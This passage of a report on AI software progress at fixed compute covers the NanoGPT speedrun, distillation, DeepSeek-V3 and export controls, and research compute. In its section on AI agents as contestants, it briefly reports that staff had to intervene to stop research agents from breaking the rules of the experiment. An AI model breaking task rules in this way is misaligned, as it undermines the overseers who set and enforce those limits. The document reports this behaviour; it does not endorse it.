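Together, the two tracks give a rare direct measurement of frontier progress at fixed compute. In May 2024, 45 minutes of training on this machine produced a model with a loss of 3.28. Less than a year later, 24.5 minutes on the same machine produced one with a loss of 2.92. On average, the new model gives the correct next token a probability about 1.4 (e^0.36) times as high. With the old code, the same improvement had required nearly eight times as much training time. Here too, other researchers had already found most of the methods.

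The speedrun usually measures catch-up progress because its target is fixed. Q Labs runs a contest whose limited-compute track instead gives each contestant at most one hour on eight H100s, and the lowest loss wins.

At the largest scale, the evidence for Muon is that developers have adopted it. METR notes that the developers of two very large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, used it for training. They presumably had good reasons, but their choice doesn't show how much compute Muon saved them.

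Karpathy's nanochat, a program for training a small chatbot, also uses many ideas from the speedrun. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he says that 3.04 hours of training on eight H100s, at a cost of about $73, can produce a model that outperforms the original GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold, or 2.5× a year. Some of this is hardware progress, since Gundlach estimates that the price of a given amount of computation fell about 11-fold from 2019 to 2024. Dividing the 600-fold drop by 11 leaves about 54×, or 1.8× a year, for better software, better data and fuller use of the chips.

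These rates are close to what Gundlach and colleagues found by training models with old and new recipes. At around 10^18 FLOP, their experiments imply gains of about 1.58× a year from 2012 to 2023, and Gundlach calls the match with the speedrun's 1.61× suspiciously close. The results differ much more over the years both studies cover, 2019 to 2023, when the experiments give a total gain of 2.85× and the speedrun's average rate gives 6.8×. Gundlach suggests that some speedrun methods work only at one scale or only for the speedrun's target, and that the experiments probably missed some real improvements.

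Neither figure includes gains from better data, because the speedrun keeps the training text fixed. Gundlach estimates that including better data and more sensible use of it would raise the total from about 30× to 300×, or 2.2× a year. He stresses that this extra factor of ten is hard to interpret, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and much of the apparent gain from newer datasets may come from avoiding that repetition.

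### AI agents as contestants

Speedruns are also a convenient test of whether AI systems can do this research themselves. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns the contest's history into 19 tasks. In each task, an AI agent gets the program that set one record and has to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. Some versions include hints, ranging from pseudocode to a description in the style of a research paper. The best agents of mid-2025 struggled even with detailed hints, although the improvements were already public.

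Within a year, AI agents were contributing to the contest. By April 2026, according to METR, the official history credited four records jointly to people and agents. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which human contestants had missed. None of the four contributions was a deep new idea, but most recent human contributions were not either. Nobody disclosed how many failed attempts the agents had made or how much compute they had used.

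Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) describes a larger test, with 153 runs using 18 AI models. The company used a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. Most of the improvement in this version comes from the optimizer. The agents worked for days on machines with eight H200 chips and had no internet access. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600.

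Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, closing 82% of the gap with 2,726 steps. Claude Opus 5 came second, closing 54% with 2,920 steps. These percentages make the gains sound larger than they are, because the starting program takes only 1.27 times as many steps as the human record and 1.21 times as many as Fable 5's best. The figures also favor the agents somewhat, because the company launched at least three runs for most models and continued only the promising ones.

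Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. Almost every model came up with similar ideas, but the better ones experimented more carefully. They repeated borderline tests, returned to rejected ideas after the recipe had changed, and removed components that had stopped helping. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one unlucky run or a bug they had introduced. In an earlier experiment, agents apparently matched or beat the human record, which Prime Intellect says later moved past them. But its staff intervened about 100 times in that experiment, mostly to check on the agents and sometimes to stop them breaking the rules or fixating on one method.

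The most dramatic figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company says it gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

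The rise from 3× to 52× is good evidence that the models got much better at this task, but much weaker evidence of how quickly training in general could improve. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where the starting code is already good, dozens of people working over two years gained little from making the same operations run faster, and the best agents' recent gains have been a few percent to about 20%.

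### Running models on a fixed machine

Someone running models on a single computer wants the most capable model whose parameters fit in its memory. A dense model also does about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so a smaller model that performs as well as a larger one saves both memory and compute when it runs.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025) measured how long the best AI performance takes to reach a home computer. In August 2025, a single top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run open models that matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautions that developers may tune small models more heavily for benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. The comparison also lets the card improve over time, so it doesn't isolate software progress.

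Comparing models by size avoids having to account for the graphics card. In *Densing law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2025) define a model's *capability density* as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the model's own parameter count. A model with 10 billion parameters that performs as well as a reference model with 40 billion has a density of 4. They find that the highest density among open models doubles about every 3.5 months, or grows about 11× a year.

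This is much faster than the 1.6× a year from the speedrun, partly because density doesn't account for training compute. Developers can improve a small model by training it on far more text than would be efficient if they were minimizing training compute alone. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that is about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the training compute of GPT-3, which has 22 times as many parameters. This version of Llama 3 takes far less compute to run than GPT-3, but some of that saving comes from using more compute in training.

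Prices give a third measure, because they reflect both a model's size and how many tokens it uses to answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 5× to 10× a year. Prices can fall because of competition, cheaper hardware or better software. To reduce the effect of competition on profit margins, the researchers looked only at open models, which any company can host. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3× a year for software.

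If the two estimates cover comparable models, software accounts for about half to two-thirds of the fall in price, measured on a logarithmic scale. The 3× yearly rate is also well below the 11× from capability density. One likely reason is that reasoning models produce many more tokens per answer, so even a small one can be fairly expensive to use.

### How distillation works

Many small models get part of their ability from distillation. The developer runs a large model, the *teacher*, on many texts or questions, records its outputs, and trains a smaller model, the *student*, to reproduce them.

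In the classic version, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Training adjusts the student to reduce

−Σ p(w) ln q(w),

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w and q(w) is the student's. Suppose a sentence begins "The cat sat on the". Ordinary training text contains one continuation, perhaps "mat". A teacher might give "mat" 60%, "sofa" 30% and "floor" 10%, so the student learns about three plausible continuations from one example.

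Developers can also train the student on text that the teacher writes, such as worked solutions to math problems. They can check the answers and keep only the correct ones. This method doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities, so developers can use a model that another company sells as a service. American companies accuse some Chinese laboratories of doing this.

A hypothetical example shows how much compute the usual accounting can leave out. Suppose a teacher model with 500 billion parameters took 10^25 FLOP to train. Generating 100 billion tokens with it takes about 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^11 = 10^23 FLOP. Training a student model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, including the teacher's, takes about 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Training the student therefore takes less compute than generating the teacher's text, and is only about 0.6% of the total.

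As with DistilBERT, counting only the student's training understates what a developer without a teacher would need. But counting all of the teacher's training toward one student would overstate that student's share, since a company can use the same teacher for many students and sell access to it. For someone who only wants to run the model on a graphics card, how the teacher's training is counted hardly matters.

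Nobody has cleanly separated distillation from the other causes of progress in small models. Companies rarely disclose which models produced their training data, and ordinary web text now includes a lot of AI-written material, so a model can learn from another model's output without its developers choosing that. If *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is right to attribute most of the fall in the compute needed to run models to distillation, much of the recent improvement on fixed machines has depended on larger training runs elsewhere.

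## Chinese laboratories under chip export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have still released models nearly as good as the best American ones, and people often cite this as proof that better software can make up for missing hardware. The best-documented of these models, DeepSeek-V3, took about one-eleventh as many chip-hours to train as an American model of similar quality.

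The export controls slowed the growth of Chinese companies' compute and lowered the quality of the chips they could buy, but did not hold their compute fixed. The companies kept adding chips and could rent more abroad. They also built on published American research. Their record is therefore good evidence about catch-up progress, but much weaker evidence about progress under a compute cap.

### What the controls limited

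The rules have changed direction several times. All the chips in the table come from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US bars the H100. Nvidia designs the H800 for China, with the same computing speed but slower links between chips. |
| October 2023 | The US bars the H800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, computes 6.7 times slower than the H100 but has fast memory. |
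| December 2024 | The US restricts exports of high-bandwidth memory, which chips need to run large models quickly. |
| January 2026 | The US starts to consider sales of the H200, an improved H100, case by case. |
| November 2026 | The US requires licenses for chips in foreign data centers that rent a lot of computing to Chinese companies. Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China. |

In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim say the US government made a mistake by letting Nvidia sell the H800 for a year. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in just under two months. At the computing speed of the H20, the chip Nvidia could sell under the later, tighter rule, the same run would have needed about 13,700 chips to finish in the same time, or just over a year on 2,048. Under that rule, training V3 would have been much more expensive but still possible.

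Chinese companies received fewer chips under the H200 policy than US approvals suggested. By May 2026 the US government had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), but approvals are not completed sales. China's government restricted imports to encourage companies to use domestic chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland when Nvidia stopped shipping.

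China's total supply of chips still grew quickly, so its hardware was not fixed. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of CSIS, projects that China would have 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million. About 790,000 of the Chinese chips were H800s and A800s (which are based on an older chip) sold before the 2023 ban. More than 80% of China's total consists of deliveries projected for 2024 and 2025, half of them made by the Chinese company Huawei. Most of China's chips are much weaker than American ones, so the gap in compute is larger than the gap in numbers.

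### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. In the company's own tests (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024), it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed how much compute those models took, so V3's compute is usually compared with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model released five months earlier that Sanderson and colleagues describe as comparable to V3 or worse.

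| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Parameters used for each token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training text | 14.8 trillion tokens | about 15 trillion tokens |
| Estimated training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) |

The compute estimates equal 6 times the number of parameters used per token times the number of tokens. V3 took 11 times less compute, measured in either FLOP or chip-hours. It also used 11 times fewer parameters per token, on about the same amount of text, which accounts for nearly the whole reduction.

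Sanderson and colleagues treat the factor of 11 as a rough compute-equivalent gain, but warn that the two models differ in several other ways, including their chips. The choice of baseline matters at least as much, because Meta had chosen a dense network although researchers had published the mixture-of-experts alternative years earlier. If the factor of 11 measured five months of general software progress, the annual rate would be more than 300×.

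A comparison with GPT-4, which came out 21 months before V3, gives a much more ordinary rate. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 6 times as much as V3's. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, roughly the rate that Ho and colleagues found in 2024, it falls by a factor of 2^(21/8), or 6.2, in 21 months. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so it was probably somewhat ahead of the trend, but not by an order of magnitude.

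### How V3 saves computation and bandwidth

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In most of its layers, a small component called a *router* scores every expert for each token. The eight highest-scoring experts process the token, and so does a shared part of the layer that is used for every token. The layer then adds up the results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. The model can therefore store what it has learned in 671 billion parameters while using only 5.5% of them for each token.

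The experts are on different chips, so if the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the other chips have to wait for that expert's chip to finish. Developers usually prevent this by penalizing uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable number to each expert's score and uses the adjusted score only to choose experts. Suppose the router has one expert left to choose for a token, and expert A scores 0.60 while expert B scores 0.55. If A has been overloaded, training gradually lowers its number, perhaps to −0.10. A's adjusted score is then 0.50, so the router sends the token to B. The weight of B's result still depends on its original score of 0.55.

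Mixture of experts reduces arithmetic but not memory use, because the chips still have to hold every parameter. It also adds communication, since tokens have to be sent to the chips that hold their experts. This is one reason Sanderson and colleagues think it helps large projects most. They cite an earlier DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters that used 40% as much compute as a dense Llama 2 model to match its performance, a gain of only 2.5×.

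V3's compressed attention memory saves resources mostly when the finished model runs. To produce a new token, a transformer uses information from all the earlier ones. It normally stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values, to avoid recomputing them. In long texts these numbers take up a lot of memory, and moving them around can take longer than the arithmetic. V3 instead stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer, plus a small part that encodes the token's position, and reconstructs the keys and values from these, which takes a little extra arithmetic. DeepSeek says the model performs about as well as one with ordinary attention.

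Kimi K3, a Chinese model from 2026, uses the same method in some of its layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that K3 needs about 23 gigabytes to store a million tokens of text, about one-thirteenth of what a 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs, even though K3 is far larger.

The third technique is 8-bit arithmetic. Developers usually train language models with 16-bit numbers. Using 8 bits saves memory and can in theory double the speed, but an 8-bit number can take at most 256 values. Programs therefore rescale the numbers in a matrix to fit the available range. If one number is extreme, rescaling can shrink the ordinary ones so much that they round to zero. DeepSeek rescales small groups of numbers separately (128 at a time for the network's intermediate results), so an extreme value affects only its own group.

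The H800 also loses precision when it adds up many 8-bit products. In one of DeepSeek's tests, sums of 4,096 terms were off by up to nearly 2%. To limit this error, DeepSeek's code moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms. In trials with two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss from 8-bit training stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

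DeepSeek wrote custom communication code to cope with the H800's slower links. Its chips are grouped into nodes of eight. Chips in the same node exchange data at 160 gigabytes a second, but the links between nodes carry only 50. Because V3's experts are spread over many nodes, sending data took about as long as computing. If the chips had alternated between the two, they would have spent about half their time waiting.

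DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule lets the chips compute on one batch of text while they exchange data for another. The code also sends each token to at most four nodes. Each token crosses the slow link to a node only once, and the fast links inside the node then carry it to the right experts. This communication uses 20 of the 132 processor cores on each chip.

The 8-bit arithmetic and the communication code make each operation faster but don't reduce the number of operations. Based on the figures in the table, V3's chips averaged about 330 trillion useful operations a second, almost exactly the same as Meta's H100s. Since 8-bit arithmetic could in theory have doubled the speed, communication and other overhead presumably used up much of the benefit. DeepSeek's engineers made up for the H800's weaker links but did not get far more computation out of each chip.

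### What the $5.6 million leaves out

News reports often gave V3's cost as $5.6 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek says this figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and ablations. The main training, on 14.8 trillion tokens, accounted for $5.3 million. The final stage, which turned the model into a chatbot, took only 5,000 chip-hours, or about $10,000.

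The comparison with Llama is still fair in this respect, because Meta's 30.84 million hours also exclude research. But $5.6 million is a poor estimate of what it would cost another company to create V3 from scratch. DeepSeek had already tested the attention method and the mixture-of-experts design in an earlier model, V2. It also improved V3's reasoning by training it on the outputs of one of its R1 reasoning models, and the $5.6 million doesn't include the cost of training that model.

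DeepSeek hasn't disclosed its research compute, but it could have been several times what the final run used. That run occupied the 2,048 H800s for 57 days. Running experiments on the same chips for the rest of the year would have taken more than five times as many chip-hours. DeepSeek also had 10,000 A100s, which it bought before the controls began.

### Later models and the chips behind them

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 in July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses 104 billion of them for each token, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek's V3 uses. If K3 and V3 had trained on the same amount of text, K3 would have taken nearly three times as much compute to train.

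According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), both R1 and K3 came close to the leading models of their time on popular benchmarks. R1 had been remarkably cheap to use, but K3 was not, with Moonshot charging $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Performance near the frontier had again come with a larger model.

The chips had also improved. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 analysis by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, looks for traces of hardware in published models. Before training, a program fills a network with random numbers, whose order depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers but leaves a faint trace of the originals. Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H800, have 132 cores, while its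 newer Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. DePue generated the random numbers for each possible arrangement and checked which ones matched the published models.

V4 and K3 match Blackwell chips, which Nvidia can't sell to China without a license, while earlier models from both companies match Hopper. The matches are at least 49 standard deviations above random variation, while the best match by chance would reach about 8. The method also identified the right chips for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed them. It identifies the chips that created a model's starting values, which only suggests that the same chips did the training. It doesn't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law.

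DePue estimates that the larger version of V4 needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, and that K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000. These estimates are rough (the wider ranges run from 750 to 8,000), but if they are right, DeepSeek trained V4 on about as many chips as it used for V3, and each chip was much faster.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4 keeps V3's mixture-of-experts design with small changes, but removes the limit on how many nodes each token can reach, which had been a way around slow links. The company says it redesigned how it divides the work among chips to keep training efficient. Better links between the new chips may also have helped. If so, part of V3's engineering was an adaptation to the H800 rather than a lasting improvement.

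Not every Chinese laboratory has switched to Blackwell chips. The newest models from Zhipu (the developer of GLM), Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and StepFun that Unemployment Labs could test all match Hopper. The match doesn't show whether the chips were H800s or the H100s and H200s that were harder to get.

Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash came out in October 2026 and Kimi K3.1-Pro in November, and both match Blackwell. K3.1-Pro began from the same random numbers as K3, so it may be the same model with more training at the end.

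DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September and an update on October 17. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out 'faster, leaner' updated AI model* reports that the model's top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard academic questions, rose from 39.1 to 42.6 and that its answers became shorter. DeepSeek called this a minor update, so the network is probably the same size. If so, the model improved in five weeks without needing more compute to run. However, DeepSeek measured the scores itself, and nobody outside the company knows how much training the update took.

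Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* reports DeepSeek's claim that its updated model beat Claude Opus 5 on a software development test, 77 to 74. Anthropic had already released a newer model than Opus 5 by then. The Chinese state-owned newspaper also gives a price of $0.59 to $1.19 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Opus 5. But companies can set prices below or far above their costs, so a 20-fold gap in price doesn't mean a 20-fold gap in computing.

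### Chips from outside the official count

Chinese companies could legally rent time on Blackwell chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rules barred sales to Chinese companies in third countries but didn't clearly bar data centers there from renting chip time to those companies. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs the controls, now claims that such rentals were illegal all along.

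BIS's new rule took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It applies when a data center gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, a conversion reported in The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A foreign cluster like the one that trained DeepSeek-V3 would have nearly three times the threshold's computing power.

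The reaction to the rule suggests that rented chips mattered. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said it "sets everyone back in China", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

Smuggling is harder to measure. UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models*, which relays a TechCrunch report, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 2 million advanced chips reached China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid the final buyer. CSIS's total of 4.6 million excludes both smuggled chips and foreign data centers. If the secondhand figure is right, adding smuggled chips would raise that total by more than 40%, and the added chips would probably be better than average.

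These gaps make it hard to calculate how much Chinese laboratories achieved per chip. V3 is the exception, because DeepSeek disclosed the chips and hours used to train it. For later models, strong performance despite a small official chip supply could reflect uncounted chips rather than software progress.

### Did scarcity cause the efficiency?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls backfired because Chinese engineers who couldn't buy more hardware had to find efficient methods, while companies with plenty of chips have little reason to use them carefully. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a similar case, attributing DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data.

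Lin and Heim reply that efficiency improves everywhere, and that American companies also work within budgets and release small, cheap versions of their models. They compound the eight-month halving time over 12 years to get a 262,000-fold fall in the compute needed. That total is far too precise, since it comes from compounding 18 halvings and goes well beyond any gain in the data behind the rate. But they are right that language models were getting more efficient quickly before the controls existed.

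They also point out that scarcity limits experiments, and argue that if it drove innovation, startups with few chips would lead the field. This argument is weaker, because startups also lack money, staff and data. Tight budgets do sometimes produce methods that large laboratories adopt. For example, Muon came from the NanoGPT speedrun, and Moonshot adopted it for Kimi K2.

V3's techniques allow a more direct test, because if scarcity caused the efficiency, the largest savings should come from methods that DeepSeek developed because of the controls. The largest saving came from mixture of experts. Researchers at Google, which had plenty of chips, published a modern version in 2017 and a much larger version in the following years. DeepSeek's contribution was to divide the network into smaller experts and balance them better. Another of V3's techniques, training the model to predict several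 tokens ahead, built on a 2024 paper from Meta.

The communication code fits the Brookings argument much better. Because of the controls, the H800 had slower links, which DeepSeek worked around with unusually detailed code. But this code mostly recovered speed lost to the slower links, and a company with H100s would have lost less. It doesn't explain why V3 needed 11 times fewer operations than Llama.

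DeepSeek may still have used mixture of experts earlier or more aggressively because chips were scarce, but nobody can observe what its engineers would have done with unlimited chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", and Chinese laboratories seem to have moved to better chips as soon as they could get them. In October 2026 DeepSeek's service went down for about five hours, which some experts blamed on a shortage of computing power.

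The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Suppose the controls leave a laboratory with a third of the chips it would have had, and its engineers respond by getting 1.5 times as much out of each one. Scarcity has made the laboratory more efficient, as Brookings argues, but its effective compute is half what it would have been without the controls, as Lin and Heim would expect.

### Learning from American models

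If American companies are right that some Chinese laboratories distilled American models without permission, then some of the compute behind those laboratories' models was in American data centers, and a count of Chinese chips would not include it.

DeepSeek says that distillation from its own R1 model notably improved V3's reasoning, yet V3's entire final training stage took only 0.2% of its chip-hours. A small training budget therefore doesn't rule out a contribution from another company's model, which could have had a similar effect with similarly little compute.

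But distillation in the final stage of training can't explain most of V3's efficiency. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 was already the strongest open model of its kind before that stage began, and by then it had used nearly all of its training compute. Distillation could account for more only if the 14.8 trillion tokens of earlier training data included a lot of text written by other models. The data probably included some, since there was so much of it on the web by 2024, but American developers' training data probably did too.

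### A lag of a few months

In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson estimated that open models were about 4 months behind. Their estimate covers open models from any country, though Chinese companies make many of the best ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that two Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind on cybersecurity tasks. Neither estimate covers every skill. Companies also sometimes hold back a finished model for months, so the lag between releases can differ from the lag between laboratories.

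These lags seem short for companies with far fewer chips, but they are about what one would expect when the frontier is moving fast. Suppose the leading laboratory's training compute grows 4.5× a year and better methods add another 3×. Its *effective compute*, meaning training compute adjusted for better methods, then grows 13.5× a year. If a follower uses equally good methods and its compute grows at the same rate, a lag of t months means that the leader has

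13.5^(t/12)

times as much training compute. For 4 months this is 2.4 times as much, and for 7 months it is 4.6 times. If better methods add 10× a year instead of 3×, the figures are 3.6 and 9.2. So a follower could have several times less compute than the leader, use no better methods, and still be only a few months behind.

If training compute stopped growing at both laboratories while methods kept improving 3× a year, the same 4.6-fold gap in compute would put the follower about 17 months behind instead of 7. The follower would also depend more on its own discoveries, because the leader would produce fewer new results for it to copy. A short lag is therefore evidence about catch-up progress, not about how quickly the leader would have advanced without adding chips.

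## How much research compute stood behind the gains

Most measurements of software progress leave out research compute. Where researchers have tracked it, it grew as software improved. Many past improvements took little computation to develop, but recent ones took far more. Freezing research compute would therefore probably have slowed progress without stopping it. The size of the slowdown depends largely on how well researchers can make up for running fewer experiments, and the main estimates of that contradict each other.

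### How Fishtest checks a change to Stockfish

Stockfish's developers have tested changes on Fishtest since 2013, using volunteers' computers. According to Fishtest's documentation, a program on each computer downloads the current version of Stockfish, the changed version and a set of openings. It compiles both versions, plays a batch of games between them and uploads the results.

Fishtest keeps playing games until the results are clear enough to accept or reject a change, so the number of games varies. As results come in, it compares how likely they would be if the change added a set number of Elo points with how likely they would be if it added nothing. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, the test accepts the change when the results are about 19 times as likely under the first assumption, and rejects it when they are about 19 times as likely under the second. Tests of clearly good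 or bad changes end early, which saves compute.

Even so, a test can take tens of thousands of games, because most changes add very little. A gain of 2 Elo raises the expected score from 50% to 50.29%. If 85% of games are draws, it takes about 18,000 games to reduce the standard error to half of that 0.29-point difference. A gain of 1 Elo needs four times as many games, about 72,000. At roughly a minute of processor time per game, the longer test would take 50 days on one processor, so a developer working alone with one processor could run about seven a year.

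Between June and November 2026, Fishtest used about 700 years of processor time, equivalent to about 1,700 processors running day and night. That many processors could finish the same 72,000 games in about 43 minutes.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found that the number of Stockfish tests completed per day rose by 23% a year, which compounds to about tenfold from 2013 to 2024. They estimate that Stockfish's efficiency on a fixed machine rose by 55% a year.

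When Stockfish's developers released version 17.1, they wrote that reliable testing resources are key to the engine's progress. Stockfish gained 120 Elo in the first 12 months of Fishtest, its shared testing system, but some of that gain may have come from new contributors the system attracted. Fishtest's computing is also only part of the research effort. The idea for Stockfish's neural network, for example, came from programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

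### What 36 innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in the language models Llama 3, from Meta, or V3, from DeepSeek. For each one, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments, including ablations, reported in the paper that introduced it. The experiments in the original transformer paper, for example, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips.

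Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fit under various compute caps. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. The totals below come from the figures in his appendix.

| Cap on FLOP per innovation | Innovations within the cap | Examples that fit under this cap but not the one above |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 14 of 36 | Transformer, AdamW, rotary position encoding |
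| 10^21 | 18 of 36 | Flash Attention, SwiGLU, RMSNorm |
| 10^22 | 24 of 36 | DeepSeek's method for balancing experts |
| 10^23 | 29 of 36 | Llama 3's scaling laws |
| 10^24 | 36 of 36 | Chinchilla scaling, DeepSeek's mixture of experts |

Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations. Most of these are ways of doing the same calculation more efficiently, so developers didn't need a full training run to show that the model still learned. But some needed many chips for a short time. Testing one method for dividing training among chips took the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

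Barnett concludes from these results that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow software progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. But most of the innovations that fit under a tight cap are older ones. A cap of 10^21 FLOP would have allowed 15 of the 22 innovations from before 2023, 3 of the 6 from 2023, and none of the 8 from 2024.

Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the amount used grew by 2.53× a year (95% interval 1.86× to 3.38×). The computation available per dollar grew by only about 1.3× a year, so cheaper chips alone don't explain the increase. If the trend continued, the median innovation would use 10^24 FLOP in 2028. A fixed amount of compute that was enough for the experiments behind 100 innovations one year would be enough for about 40 the next year and 6 after three years.

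That calculation assumes researchers needed all the compute they used. They may have run larger experiments simply because they had more chips. Barnett expects that researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. Like Cunningham and colleagues, he thinks these researchers might look for different kinds of improvement.

Barnett's totals leave out unpublished failed attempts, most later tests at larger scale and the earlier research that each paper built on. They also exclude methods that companies keep secret and everything developers do after the main training. The missing compute could be large. The experiments he counted total about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of what DeepSeek used for V3's training run alone.

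### Ideas that work only in small models

Some of the experiments that used the most compute tested whether earlier findings held at larger scale. The Chinchilla experiments, which corrected the scaling rule that Kaplan and colleagues had based on small models, used about 10^23 FLOP, roughly 2,600 times as much as the experiments in the transformer paper.

The compute used to test 8-bit arithmetic rose in a similar way. In Barnett's list, the experiments in a 2022 paper on 8-bit number formats took 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and those in a 2023 paper that applied 8-bit training to language models took about 20 times as much. Experiments on training a model to predict several tokens ahead, in Meta's paper and DeepSeek's own tests, took a combined 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a sixth of V3's training compute.

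A good idea can also look useless in small experiments. Epoch AI suggests that training a model on human ratings of its answers, or training it to reason at length, would probably have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2. Both became very important for models like GPT-4 and GPT-5. Researchers could have thought of these methods with little compute, but they needed large models to test whether they were useful.

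A laboratory with frozen research compute could still run large experiments if it already had enough chips, but it would have to run fewer of them or use less compute for other work. A cap at GPT-2's level would be much more restrictive, because it would rule out the large experiments altogether.

### GPT-5 and the compute around it

In September 2025 Epoch AI judged that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. But OpenAI's total research compute was growing, so the company could try more training recipes and learn from more models before it trained GPT-5. This growth weakens GPT-5 as evidence that software can advance the frontier without more compute.

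*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. That would make research a quarter of the two combined. The ratio doesn't show how much of the training compute went to models that OpenAI never released, so the share spent on finding better methods could be higher.

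If Meta had spent even a third as much compute on research as on training Llama 3.1 405B, its research would have used about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times the total for the published experiments behind all 36 innovations in Barnett's list. Failed runs and repeated tests could account for much of the difference.

In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho writes that there is some chance OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5. If OpenAI did the same for GPT-5, then GPT-5's own training compute leaves out the training of GPT-4.5, one of the most expensive steps in producing GPT-5.

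### Returns to research effort

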